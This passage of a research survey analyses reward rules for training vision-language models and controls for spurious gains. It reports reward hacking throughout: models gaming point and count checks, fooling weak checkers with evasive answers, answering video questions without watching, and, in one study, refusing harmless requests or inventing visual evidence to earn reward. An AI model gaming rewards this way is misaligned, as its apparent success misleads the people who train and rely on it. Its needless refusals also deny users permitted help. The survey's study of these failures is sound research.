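The annotated box can also differ from the area where a click has the intended effect. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) compared the box rule with a reward for what the click does, using three training runs for each. Some differences of about 1.4 points changed direction from run to run, and the paper concludes that the box rule's errors act as noise that averages out. In Gupta and Joshi's terms, these are random errors, unlike those with the free boxes in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

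Questions with several targets need more checks. *PointRL* (2026) lists checks that the points cover every target, that their number is right and that none are duplicates. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026), a report on a robotics model, rewards the share of points inside the target region and subtracts 0.3 if the number of points is wrong. If the region covers three cups, three points on the same cup could pass this check. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), another robotics report, measures the distance from each predicted point to the nearest true point and from each true point to the nearest predicted point, so the two missed cups would lower the reward.

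For paths, such as the route of a robot's gripper, *Embodied-R1.5* places the same number of points along the model's path and the reference path and computes the root-mean-square distance between them. The model gets full credit below 50 units and none at 120 or more. A single point gets no credit, explicitly to prevent reward hacking. Without this rule, a point in the middle of a straight path of length $L$ would have a root-mean-square distance of $L/\sqrt{12}$, enough for full distance credit on any such path shorter than 173 units, without describing any movement. A list of nearly identical points there would also get full distance credit, and the rule doesn't cover it.

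### Counts, distances and depth

Most rules for counting require the exact number, so if the true count is 10, an answer of 9 earns no more than an answer of 2. *Youtu-VL* gives partial credit only for large counts. *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* (Li, Yang and Xu, 2026) gives partial credit for counts of any size but keeps it below one half. If the true count is 10, an answer of 9 earns 0.45 and an answer of 5 earns 0.25.

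A total can also be correct because two mistakes cancel out. For example, a model counting doors in a floor plan may miss one door and count an unrelated symbol instead. Li and colleagues therefore ask the model to draw a box around each object when the answer key includes boxes. They give half of the main reward for the count and half for the overlap between the model's boxes and the key's boxes, matched one to one.

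Suppose there are ten doors and every correct box has an IoU of 0.8. Finding all ten earns 0.90. Finding nine and boxing one wrong symbol earns 0.86, while finding nine and reporting nine earns at most 0.59. The fully correct response scores highest, but the rule still rewards a model for padding its list when it may have missed a door.

Training with this reward and two smaller terms raised Qwen3.5-9B's counting accuracy from 49.3% to 54.3%. The model also became far better at showing what it had counted, with its average IoU rising from 0.09 to 0.36. The accuracy gain came mainly from one source of floor plans and circuit diagrams with boxes in the answer key, where accuracy rose from 32.8% to 47.2%. On molecules, which had no boxes, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 67.6%.

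Distances and sizes need some tolerance, because even a careful estimate is rarely exact. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* uses

$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\,\frac{|p - p^*|}{|p^*|}\right)$$

where $p$ is the model's estimate and $p^*$ the true value. For a true distance of 2 metres, an answer of 1.8 earns 0.8, and an answer of 3 earns nothing. The rule can't tell a measurement from general knowledge. A model that answers "2 metres" for every door would earn about 0.9 or more for any door between 1.9 and 2.1 metres high.

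Depth comparisons, such as Wu and colleagues' ordering puzzle, need no error tolerance because the model only has to say which point is nearer. But the model may get the order right from the picture's layout, because things lower in the picture are usually nearer. The *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* team included counterintuitive cases in its depth test to detect such shortcuts. For three-dimensional paths, the team's training reward weights the path in the picture at 0.7 and depth at 0.3, so a model can get most of the reward without judging depth.

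### Where rules give way to a judge

Rules become unreliable when the same answer can take many forms. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two vision-language models from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, shows where one team drew the line. Each subject has its own checker:

- Rules alone mark boxes, by IoU, and text read from images, by the number of characters that would have to change.
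- A language model alone judges answers about long documents and about where a photograph was taken.
- Mathematics, charts, spatial questions and video use a rule where possible and a judge otherwise. Physics answers with units go to the judge.

The right scoring rule depends on the subject, even for plain numbers. "43" and "43.0" are the same answer in mathematics, but not when the task is to copy text from an image. For charts, the team allows a relative error in numbers but treats years separately, because a tolerance of 1% would accept 2005 when the correct answer is 2020.

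After more than 500 training steps in the team's pilot experiments, the model answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some language-model judges accepted these answers, presumably because they didn't contradict the reference. A rule that requires a number would have rejected both.

Using the judge only as a fallback doesn't remove this risk, because the judge then grades exactly the answers that the rule rejected, including evasive ones like these. It can accept a correct answer in an unusual form, but every wrong answer it accepts adds a false reward. For counting, where the answer is a single number, having no fallback seems safer.

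One drawback of rules is that a program first has to find the answer in the response. The GLM team found a language model unreliable for this on varied questions, so it trained the answering model to put special markers around its final answer. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* instead uses a judge to extract the answer when a rule can't.

In another GLM experiment, a well-tuned checker graded science and mathematics answers, while poorly tuned checkers graded answers to two kinds of general questions about images. On one kind, rewards rose without any gain in accuracy, and on the other the model learned to fool the checker. After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped growing, and test scores in those subjects fell sharply. The team concludes that one weak checker can ruin training in every subject. The experiment supports the idea that damage can spread between subjects, but two of its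 checkers were weak, so it doesn't show that one would have been enough.

### Combining the rules in one model

The two robotics reports from 2026 use most of these rewards side by side, but set them differently:

| Answer | *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | *Embodied-R1.5* |
|---|---|---|
| One box | IoU | IoU |
| One point | Falls with distance, zero at 200 units | Full below 40 units, zero at 150; or inside the region |
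| Number | Exact for counts; graded for sizes and distances | Exact after rounding to one decimal place |
| Order | Partial credit | Exact match |
| Open-ended text | Judge gives 0 or 1 | Learned reward model gives 0 to 1 |

When the scoring model fails, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* leaves the response out of training, while *Embodied-R1.5* falls back on BLEU, which measures the word sequences an answer shares with the reference. BLEU can favour a wrong answer worded like the reference, as ROUGE does in the watering-can example.

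With graded rewards, GRPO can also exaggerate small differences between answers. Suppose half of a group's boxes have an IoU of 0.90 and the other half 0.92. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if half the answers were completely wrong. Both robotics teams therefore divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that is 0.3, the advantages shrink to about ±0.03. *Youtu-VL* discards groups whose rewards differ too little.

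*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* also found that graded rewards favour short, direct answers, while all-or-nothing rewards favour longer reasoning. It trained a separate model on each kind of reward and merged the two. *Embodied-R1.5* used a single model and didn't require written reasoning. On pointing tasks, the model learned to give coordinates with almost no written reasoning, because reasoning earned no extra reward there.

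## What the training changes: accuracy, transfer and use of the video

Training on any of these rewards usually raises a model's score on similar questions. The model may have become better at following events, but it may also have learned to write its answer in a readable form or to favour common answers. To try to separate these explanations, Sadhu and Cooper trained four open vision-language models with GRPO and tested each on the same questions with the video's frames in order, with the frames shuffled, and with no frames. Comparing the scores on ordered and shuffled frames shows whether the correct order helps. The blind test, without frames, shows how well a model can score using only the wording of the question and a habit of guessing.

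### Simulated collisions as a source of rewards

Some of the training questions came from CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of simple objects moving and colliding. In *CLEVRER* (2019), Yi, Gan and colleagues wrote four types of question about the videos: what is in the scene, what caused an event, what will happen next, and what would have happened if something had been different. The simulator supplies exact answer keys. The set has 20,000 videos, half of them for training (*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, 2023). Models in 2019 did well on the first type of question but poorly on the other three.

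However, CLEVRER wasn't designed for single-letter answers. Of the 300 "what if" questions that Sadhu and Cooper first set aside for testing, only 105 have one correct option, while 99 have two and 96 have three. When a question had several correct options, their conversion program kept only the last one as the answer key. They later restricted the test to the 105 questions with one correct option, but the program had already prepared the training data by the same rule.

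This flaw could have seriously harmed the training. The answer key gives D for 52% of the 300 test questions. A model that always found a correct option, but chose at random when there were several, would match the key only 62% of the time. If the training questions had a similar mix, such a model would have been rewarded only 10 percentage points more often than one that always answered D.

### Four models, three kinds of training data

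Sadhu and Cooper trained all four models on CLEVRER questions. They also trained the three Qwen models on pretext tasks alone and on an equal mixture of pretext tasks and CLEVRER questions. The 4,860 pretext tasks came from 1,215 real web videos. In each task, the model had to restore the order of shuffled segments, tell whether a clip ran backward, or pick the frame that came next. Each run lasted 1,200 updates, with eight responses per question and up to eight frames per CLEVRER clip.

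The table shows accuracy on the 105 sound questions, in percent, before and after training on CLEVRER.

| Model | Frames in order | Frames shuffled | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1 → 41.9 | 40.0 → 42.9 | 17.1 → 27.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.2 → 35.2 | 20.0 → 22.9 | 4.8 → 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7 → 63.8 | 67.6 → 66.7 | 16.2 → 31.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.6 → 30.5 | 10.5 → 30.5 | 18.1 → 23.8 |

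With the frames in order, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 4.8 points (95% interval −5.6 to 15.1), so it may not have improved. Its blind score rose by 10.5 points (interval 0.9 to 20.6). Most of the improvement on this test may therefore come from answering without looking at the video.

The blind scores probably rose because training taught the models to give a letter even without the video. All four models started below the chance level of 25% and ended close to it. A model that has no video may refuse to choose, or write something the parser can't read. The smallest model's scores support this explanation. After training on pretext tasks, it scored 50.5% with the video and 0% without it. Always choosing the same letter would have scored at least 18%, so it can't have been giving readable letters without the video.

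The same effect makes some of the ordinary gains look better than they are. Gemma gained 22.9 points, the most of the four models, but it started far below chance even with the video and ended only slightly above chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which already answered two thirds of the questions correctly, did not improve.

Qwen3-VL-4B scored 50.5% on CLEVRER after training on pretext tasks from unrelated videos, but only 35.2% after training on CLEVRER itself. CLEVRER's faulty answer keys may be one reason, since the pretext tasks had correct ones.

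### Does the order of the frames matter?

In most cases, showing the frames in order rather than shuffled made no clear difference. Sadhu and Cooper estimated the advantage of ordered frames for 41 combinations of model, training and test, and the 95% interval included zero for 38 of them. Of the 41 estimates, 22 were positive, 17 were negative and two were exactly zero.

The main exception is Qwen3-VL-4B after training on CLEVRER. It scored 12.4 points higher with ordered frames than with shuffled ones (interval 2.7 to 22.0), whereas before training it had scored slightly lower. However, chance alone should produce about one clearly positive result in 41 comparisons. After training on pretext tasks, the same model showed almost no advantage from ordered frames on CLEVRER, even though those tasks reward attention to order.

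These results don't show that the models ignore time. The median interval is 10.2 points wide, so an advantage of 3 or 4 points would usually go undetected. Shuffled frames also still show the state of objects, so a model that sees a whole glass in one frame and its pieces in another can work out which came first. Other questions can be answered without knowing the order at all. A stricter test would use questions whose correct answer depends on the order of events.

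### Large losses on real videos

Sadhu and Cooper then tested the models on real videos, with 300 questions about time from NExT-QA and 306 from MVBench, a broader test. After Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on CLEVRER alone, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.0% on NExT-QA and from 62.1% to 36.9% on MVBench. On one MVBench task, about the order in which characters appear, it fell from 85.3% to 11.8%.

A score of 11.8% is lower than guessing would normally give, which suggests a cause other than weaker vision. The model may have learned to favour the letter D from the faulty keys, or it may have written answers that the parser couldn't read. The records of these runs don't include the chosen letters or the share of readable answers, so neither explanation can be checked. The other models didn't collapse after the same training. Qwen3-VL-4B gained 2.7 and 8.2 points on the two tests, Gemma gained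 22.2 on MVBench, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 4.3 on NExT-QA.

Mixing in pretext tasks cut Qwen3-VL-8B's drop on NExT-QA from 26.7 points to 2.7, and the interval for the smaller drop includes zero. Adding real-video questions from NExT-QA's training set worked about as well, with drops of 1.0 point on NExT-QA and 2.3 on MVBench. But the length of training was fixed, so every added task also replaced a CLEVRER question. The pretext tasks may have protected the model's other skills, or training on fewer CLEVRER questions may have done less damage. A shorter run on CLEVRER alone would help distinguish between these explanations.

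Each combination of model and training data also had only one run, so another run of Qwen3-VL-8B might not collapse in the same way.

### Imitation did slightly better than reward

Sadhu and Cooper's comparison of SFT with GRPO is more reliable. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B three times with each method, for 1,200 updates per run, using only CLEVRER questions with one correct option. On new scenes, the untrained model scored 60.7%, the GRPO models averaged 67.4% and the SFT models averaged 71.3%. GRPO trailed SFT by 3.89 points (97.5% interval 0.45 to 7.36). The parser could read every answer, so the gap reflects which options the models chose. GRPO also showed no clear advantage in using frame order.

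On real videos, GRPO trailed SFT by 7.9 points on NExT-QA and 4.1 on MVBench, but much of the gap came from unreadable answers. The parser failed on 10.3% of the GRPO models' answers on NExT-QA and 5.2% on MVBench, and on almost none of the SFT models'. On questions where both kinds of model gave a readable answer, GRPO was 0.75 points ahead on NExT-QA and 0.58 behind on MVBench, and both intervals include zero. This comparison may slightly favor GRPO because it excludes the questions on which GRPO's answers were unreadable, which may have been harder.

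This could happen because the reward depended only on choosing the right option, and the parser accepted several ways of writing it. The SFT models learned from examples in a strict format and kept to it, while the GRPO models used that format in fewer than 1% of their CLEVRER answers. This didn't lower their reward in training, but on unfamiliar questions the parser sometimes couldn't find their answer.

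Answer extraction can also exaggerate the gains from training. On general multiple-choice tests, *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four seven-billion-parameter language models, which others had trained on mathematics, with their untrained versions. The average gain was 22.5 points with standard parsers but only 4.0 with a parser that also recognised answers outside the expected box, because the untrained models had often written the right answer in the wrong place. For a larger model with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, so the size of this effect has to be measured each time.

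Sadhu and Cooper's result need not contradict the jigsaw experiments. Their clearest finding concerns new questions of the kind the models had trained on, while Wang and colleagues measured transfer from puzzles to other tasks. In the jigsaw experiments, reinforcement learning with direct answers beat SFT on all four transfer tests, by 2 to 7 points. Copying the answers to collision questions is good practice for more collision questions, but copying the positions of puzzle pieces may teach little about other tasks. The two studies overlap only on transfer, where Sadhu and Cooper found hardly any difference between the two methods once the answers were readable. Sadhu and Cooper also used a larger model, and videos instead of photographs.

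### Training without pictures

A blind test shows whether a model needs the picture to answer, but not whether it learned anything from the pictures during training. To find that out, Ye, Jiang and colleagues trained models on blank grey images and then tested them on real ones (*Same Reward, Different Skills*, 2026).

The first experiment used geometry problems with diagrams. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the real diagrams raised its accuracy by 23.8 points, and training with grey images raised it by 12.5, about half as much. For the 7B version, training with grey images produced 78% of the gain from real diagrams. When the diagrams were removed at test time, the 3B models gained less than 5 points, whether they had trained with real diagrams or grey images. Judged by that test alone, the improvement would have seemed visual, although the models could learn much of it without seeing diagrams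 in training.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, got a similar result on the same problems, even when they paired each problem with a randomly chosen wrong diagram. In some cases, this training worked better than training on the correct diagrams. One likely reason is that the text of a geometry problem often contains enough information for the model to practise useful reasoning steps and sometimes reach the right answer.

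Such gains are still real, because a model that reasons better about triangles can use that skill when it has a diagram, but they aren't evidence that its visual perception has improved. In two longer runs with real diagrams, Ye and colleagues even found that accuracy on geometry rose from 17.5% to about 44% while the model became worse at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate.

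The team then built a training task that requires looking at the picture. Each picture is a plot of labelled points, and the model typically has to give the x-coordinate of the lowest one. Each plot is paired with another that has the same question but differs in one relevant fact, such as the position of the lowest point. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer to both, so it can't get both right.

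After 100 steps of ordinary GRPO on plots with 8 or 12 points, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots with 20 points. It scored zero when tested with grey images instead. After 30 steps, training on real plots had raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points more than training on grey images, which gave essentially no gain. This held in each of four repeated runs. The reward was the usual one for a correct answer and correct format, so the difference came from the questions.

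Ye and colleagues also kept the real plots but added a text description from which the model could read the answer. The models earned almost the full reward in training, but their accuracy on new plots without descriptions rose by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for models trained without the descriptions. A high training reward therefore doesn't show that a model used the picture it was given, which matters for developers who add captions or object lists to video questions.

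The vision encoder stayed frozen in the plot experiments, so the language model must have become better at using the same visual information. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning usually helps perception. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) found that models gained more when they had more room to improve in reasoning, and less when they had more room to improve in perception. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that rewarding correct geometry answers also improved basic perception, but so did SFT on text alone.

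### Rewards that carry no information

Another control keeps the questions and pictures but makes the reward meaningless. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy on a standard test by 29.1 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, 24.1 with rewards for matching a wrong answer, and 13.8 with rewards for putting anything in the answer box.

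Unlike Qwen models, Llama and OLMo models mostly did not improve or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards. A new training method tested only on Qwen models can therefore seem to work when almost any reward would have helped.

In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the limit that GRPO sets on each update. Even when rewards are random, this limit can strengthen habits the model already has. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing out its reasoning as computer code, which it did in 65% of responses before training and more than 90% afterwards. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. The model must also have improved in some other way, because if those two rates had stayed the same, even using code every time would have raised accuracy by only 11.5 points, about half of the gain from random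 rewards.

Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the model was given the first 60% of each problem and could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards can also help on uncontaminated tests, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The state of the model does matter. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of one OLMo model received the same responses and random rewards but improved by different amounts.

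### The same control with images

At least one visual study has trained models on wrong answers. *From Exploration to Exploitation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to click on a described item on a screen and to name breeds of cats and dogs, and in one version every answer key was wrong. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Before training | All keys wrong | All keys right |
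|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, clicking | 70.6 | 71.0 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clicking | 37.2 | 37.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, clicking | 11.2 | 17.0 | 55.2 |
| InternVL-3.5-2B, clicking | 48.6 | 49.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, breeds | 59.2 | 54.7 | 70.7 |

Wrong answer keys gave little or no improvement, even for the Qwen models, so the gains on these tasks depended on correct answers. But this control is weaker than the one in mathematics, where Shao and colleagues used wrong answers that the model itself often gave. Xu and colleagues moved the target to a random place on the screen, where the model would rarely click. Most groups of responses would then earn no reward, and GRPO would have little to reinforce.

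Random rewards avoid this problem because some responses always score higher than others. Xu and colleagues tested random rewards and format-only rewards on the clicking task. Ordinary GRPO did better than either once a small share of the keys was correct. When they added a training term that encouraged varied responses at first and confident ones later, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 5.2 points, reaching 75.8%, even with every key wrong.

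Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, compared a reward for format alone with one that also counted correct answers, using physics questions with pictures. They trained two models from outside the Qwen family three times each. Gemma 4 E2B improved from 4.7% to 7.1% with the format reward and to 18.3% with both. Molmo2-O-7B fell from 5.7% to 4.5% with the format reward but rose to 8.5% with both. Rewarding correct answers clearly helped, although a language model judged correctness rather than a fixed rule. But on SciBench, a separate physics test, the format reward alone gave Molmo more than half of its full gain, so the whole gain can't be credited to better physics.

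All of these visual experiments use still images. Sadhu and Cooper didn't try random or wrong rewards on video, and three of the four models they used are Qwen models.

### What a claim of better physical reasoning needs

No single control is enough, because each addresses a different explanation for a higher score. The table lists the most useful controls and shows whether Sadhu and Cooper's study includes them.

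| Control | Explanation it tests | In Sadhu and Cooper's study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readable answers | The model only learned the answer format | In the SFT comparison only |
| Blind test | The model answers from the wording or by guessing | Yes |
| Shuffled-frame test | The model uses what the frames show but not their order | Yes |
| Training on blank videos | The model learned nothing from the pictures | No |
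| Random or wrong rewards | Any reward would have helped | No |
| SFT on the same questions | The examples helped, not the reward | For one model |
| Videos from other sources | The model learned only one dataset | Yes |

For physical reasoning, the twin plots suggest a test that goes further than blind and shuffled-frame tests. A simulator could render two videos that differ in one physical fact, such as the speed of a ball, and the model would answer the same question about both. It would get credit only if both answers were correct, so it would have to notice the fact and work out what follows from it. Changing something irrelevant, such as the colour of the floor, should not change its answer.

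These tests also need more questions. Halving the width of Sadhu and Cooper's intervals would take about four times as many, which a simulator can produce cheaply. Developers also need to repeat the training runs, which costs more.

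## How models earn the reward without looking

Suppose a training video shows someone baking, and the question is what the cook uses to take the hot tray out of the oven: a wet sponge (A), oven gloves (B), a wooden spoon (C) or a paper bag (D). A model that sees the gloves answers B, but so does a model that ignores the video and relies on general knowledge about kitchens, and both get a reward of 1. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this shortcut "perception bypass".

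Better distractors make this shortcut less reliable but don't remove it. Suppose the options include a folded tea towel, and cooks use gloves in 85% of such clips and a towel in the rest. Always answering "gloves" earns an average reward of 0.85. A model that uses the video but misreads one clip in five averages 0.80, so training would favour responses that ignore the video.

Questions about physical events have the same weakness. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) points out that the wording of a question about pouring, sliding or a collision already narrows down the type of event. A model can then answer correctly without knowing when the event happens or which objects take part.

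### How many questions need the video

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, describe four ways in which models answer video questions from text alone:

- The wording gives a hint. A cookie that someone has "decorated" probably becomes more colourful.
- General knowledge is enough. People descending a cliff usually rely on a rope.
- The other options are implausible. A cook pours oil into the wok, not onto the floor.
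- The model imagines a typical scene that happens to be right, such as a cat grooming itself.

GPT-5-mini correctly answered 30.9% of 263,071 questions from Video-R1-260K, a widely used training set about videos and images, when given only the text. On Video-MME, a four-option test, GPT-5 scored 48.2% without the video and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2%. The researchers count every correctly answered question as answerable from text, but some of the answers must be lucky guesses. Corrected for guessing, the two Video-MME scores correspond to knowing about 31% and 44% of the answers.

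A larger audit, *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem is getting worse. It examined 115 multiple-choice video tests. Claude Opus 5 clearly beat chance on 78 of them when given only the answer options, without the question or the video. On 35 tests, methods that used no video came within 5 points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with the video, or beat it. This was true of 19% of the tests released up to 2024 and 34% of those released since.

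Language models now write or refine many questions, and Song and colleagues suspect that this makes the answers easier to work out from the text. On some of the 35 tests, a blind method may come close to Gemini's score only because the test is too hard and Gemini itself scores near chance. The audit covers only tests, but developers often generate training questions in the same way.

### Do models stop watching during training?

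These figures show that shortcuts are available, but not whether training makes models use them more. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tried to observe this directly. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B on video questions with GRPO and repeatedly tested it on 640 other five-option questions, taken from NExT-QA, about the order or progression of events. The model answered each question once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled, and Xu recorded the share of answers that stayed the same.

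That share was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the first 16 steps. It rose sharply between about steps 16 and 24, then levelled off near 0.91. A second run with a different random seed gave almost the same curve. Xu interprets the rise as a visual shortcut forming suddenly.

In other runs, Xu added a penalty to the reward:

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the correct format, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled. The strength of the penalty is $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the share of unchanged answers rose to about 0.89 and then fell to 0.67. With $\lambda = 2$, it settled at 0.48.

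The penalty worked less well when it was applied late. Xu took checkpoints from the run without a penalty and trained each for 50 more steps with the penalty at strength 1. Starting before the rise brought the share of unchanged answers down to 0.60. Starting during the rise brought it to between 0.74 and 0.78, and starting afterwards left it between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that developers should apply such a penalty early.

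However, 50 steps may have been too few to undo the change. In the longer run at strength 1, the share fell from 0.89 to 0.67 as training continued. Each strength and starting point had only one run, so the differences between them are less certain than the initial rise.

### What unchanged answers mean

Some questions don't depend on the order of the frames, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that a model ignored the video. NExT-QA seems to contain many such questions. In *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o answered up to half of NExT-QA's questions without the video, and that its score rose slightly when they shuffled the frames. Xu chose questions about time, which should depend more on order, but Sadhu and Cooper also used temporal questions from NExT-QA and rarely found a clear benefit from ordered frames. In Song and colleagues' audit,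 models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy after shuffling, on the 51 tests where the comparison was possible. A starting value of 0.75 is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that the model ignored three quarters of the videos.

The effect of shuffling a video's frames depends on the question. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) found that shuffling lowered Qwen3-VL models' scores by 37 points on questions about how something changes and by 30 points on questions about the order of events. On questions about speed, the models scored 11 points higher with the full video than with a single frame, but shuffling lowered their scores by only 1 point, so they needed several frames but didn't need them in order.

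A shuffled-frame test alone can underestimate how much models use a video. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a test about brief events, shuffling the frames lowered three models' scores by 2.4 to 7.9 points, while removing the frames that showed the decisive event lowered them by 7.7 to 15.0 points.

The rise from 0.75 to 0.91 could also come from greater confidence. A model that gives two options similar probabilities may switch between them for trivial reasons when the frames move. If training makes it favour one option more strongly, it will switch less often, whether or not that choice is based on the video. Xu doesn't report the accuracy at the start of training, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better answers. A blind test at each checkpoint would have checked more directly whether the model had stopped using the video.

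### Why the penalty lowers accuracy

Accuracy on the 640 questions was 0.82 without the penalty, 0.61 at strength 1 and 0.55 at strength 2. Xu suggests that the shortcut had inflated the first figure and that the penalty removed this inflation. We can check this by subtracting the reported averages to get the percentage of each kind of answer, as shown in the table.

| Penalty strength | Right, unchanged by shuffling | Right, changed | Wrong, unchanged | Wrong, changed |
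|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| 1 | 47 | 14 | 20 | 19 |
| 2 | 38 | 17 | 10 | 35 |

Most of the apparent improvement in "watching" comes from wrong answers that change with shuffling. At strength 2, these rise by 30 points, while right answers that change rise by 13. If the penalty had mainly taught the model to use the order of events, most of the answers that became sensitive to shuffling should have been right.

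Under the formula, at a penalty strength of 1, a correct and well-formatted answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. At strength 2, the correct answer earns −1. The model therefore earns more by answering wrongly when the correct answer doesn't depend on frame order. The penalty would make sense only for questions whose correct answer changes or can't be determined when the frames are shuffled.

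### More direct evidence that shortcuts grow

In *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR*, Liang, Ou and colleagues (2026) replaced the video segments needed to answer the question with related but uninformative generated clips, and added "None of the above" as the new correct option. They then compared how often a Qwen3-VL model chose the old answer with the original videos and with the altered ones. During ordinary GRPO training, the two rates gradually moved closer together. The model increasingly gave the answer that the text suggested, even when the video didn't support it.

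This is better evidence than Xu's because keeping the old answer is now a mistake. But the new option could explain part of the effect. If the training questions always listed a correct answer, the model may have learned that "None of the above" never earns a reward, as with NVIDIA's driving question.

Liang and colleagues also measured entropy, or how uncertain the model is about the next token, while feeding it the reference answers with and without the video. Entropy with the video fell during training, but so did the difference between the two measurements. They conclude that less of the model's confidence came from the video.

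That doesn't quite follow, because the difference can shrink just because both values fall. Suppose the entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.6 without the video and from 0.5 to 0.25 with it. The difference drops from 0.5 to 0.35, but the share of the uncertainty that the video removes rises from 50% to 58%. The altered videos are stronger evidence.

A model can also take a shortcut while watching the video. CLEVRER's "what if" questions ask, for example, which objects would collide if the yellow ball were removed. If the ball never touches anything, the model only has to report the collisions it sees. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the simulator's collision records to show that this is enough to answer 74% of the 18,473 training questions. The rest require inference, for instance because the removed object had been blocking another.

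After GRPO training on 1,000 questions of both kinds, a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 63.1% on the 1,224 test questions that require inference, but held steady or improved on the others. A blind test would not reveal this problem, because the model needs the video to see which objects collide.

To fix this, they first train a second model only on questions that observation can answer. They then train the main model with the usual reward, but also require its responses to differ from the second model's. The main model reached 79.1% on CLEVRER, 14.2 points above ordinary GRPO. If that score comes from the same test set, where only 10% of the questions require inference, most of the gain must come from questions that observation can answer. The overall score is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons better about what would have happened.

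### Three kinds of shortcut under different rewards

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* compares several rewards, mostly on still images that come with a request. The model has to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The study distinguishes three kinds of shortcut:

- In decision hacking, the model makes whichever decision tends to pay best, for example by refusing harmless requests.
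- In evidence hacking, it mentions or invents visual details to earn credit for evidence.
- In reward-form hacking, it repeats a high-scoring template whatever the picture shows.

The experimenters trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes with SFT, then with GRPO under one of three rewards. The "outcome-only" reward depends mainly on whether the model refuses. The "answer-aware" reward adds credit for sharing words with a reference answer. The "evidence-aware" reward also gives credit for naming things from a prepared list of what the picture contains, and subtracts for words that appear in neither the list nor the reference. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged whether each response was reward hacking. The table shows the percentage of responses judged to be reward hacking on 320 clear-cut test cases.

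| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware, by keywords | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked less, but size didn't make up for a bad reward. After training with the outcome-only reward, the 32-billion-parameter model gave a worse response than its SFT version in 54.9% of cases, compared with 26.4% with the answer-aware reward. Hacking was more common when the test included borderline requests, with the smallest model's rate rising from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward.

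The outcome-only reward is much cruder than one that checks for the right letter, because it doesn't check the answer's content. Refusing earns 3 points for a risky request and loses 1.5 for a harmless one, and answering reverses the signs. Of the 649 clear-cut training examples, 234 were risky. Before small adjustments for length and repetition, refusing everything earns an average of 0.12 points per example, and answering everything loses 0.12. A model that ignores the pictures does better by always refusing than by always answering, so these hacking rates don't carry over to multiple-choice video questions.

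The study argues that reinforcement learning creates new failures. In several settings, hacking was more common among responses that received a higher reward than the SFT model's response than among responses overall. This doesn't prove the point, because the SFT response could already have been a hack. Direct comparisons of the two responses are more convincing. On a ten-point scale, the smallest model's responses got worse by an average of 0.98 points under the outcome-only reward and improved by 0.21 under the answer-aware one.

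Adding the keyword check for visual evidence raised hacking by 2 to 3 points at all four model sizes. Each increase is small enough to be chance, but the increases are consistent, and the shortcut is clear from the formula. The prepared list has about 19 entries per picture, and naming five of them adds about 0.38 to the reward, even if they are irrelevant to the request.

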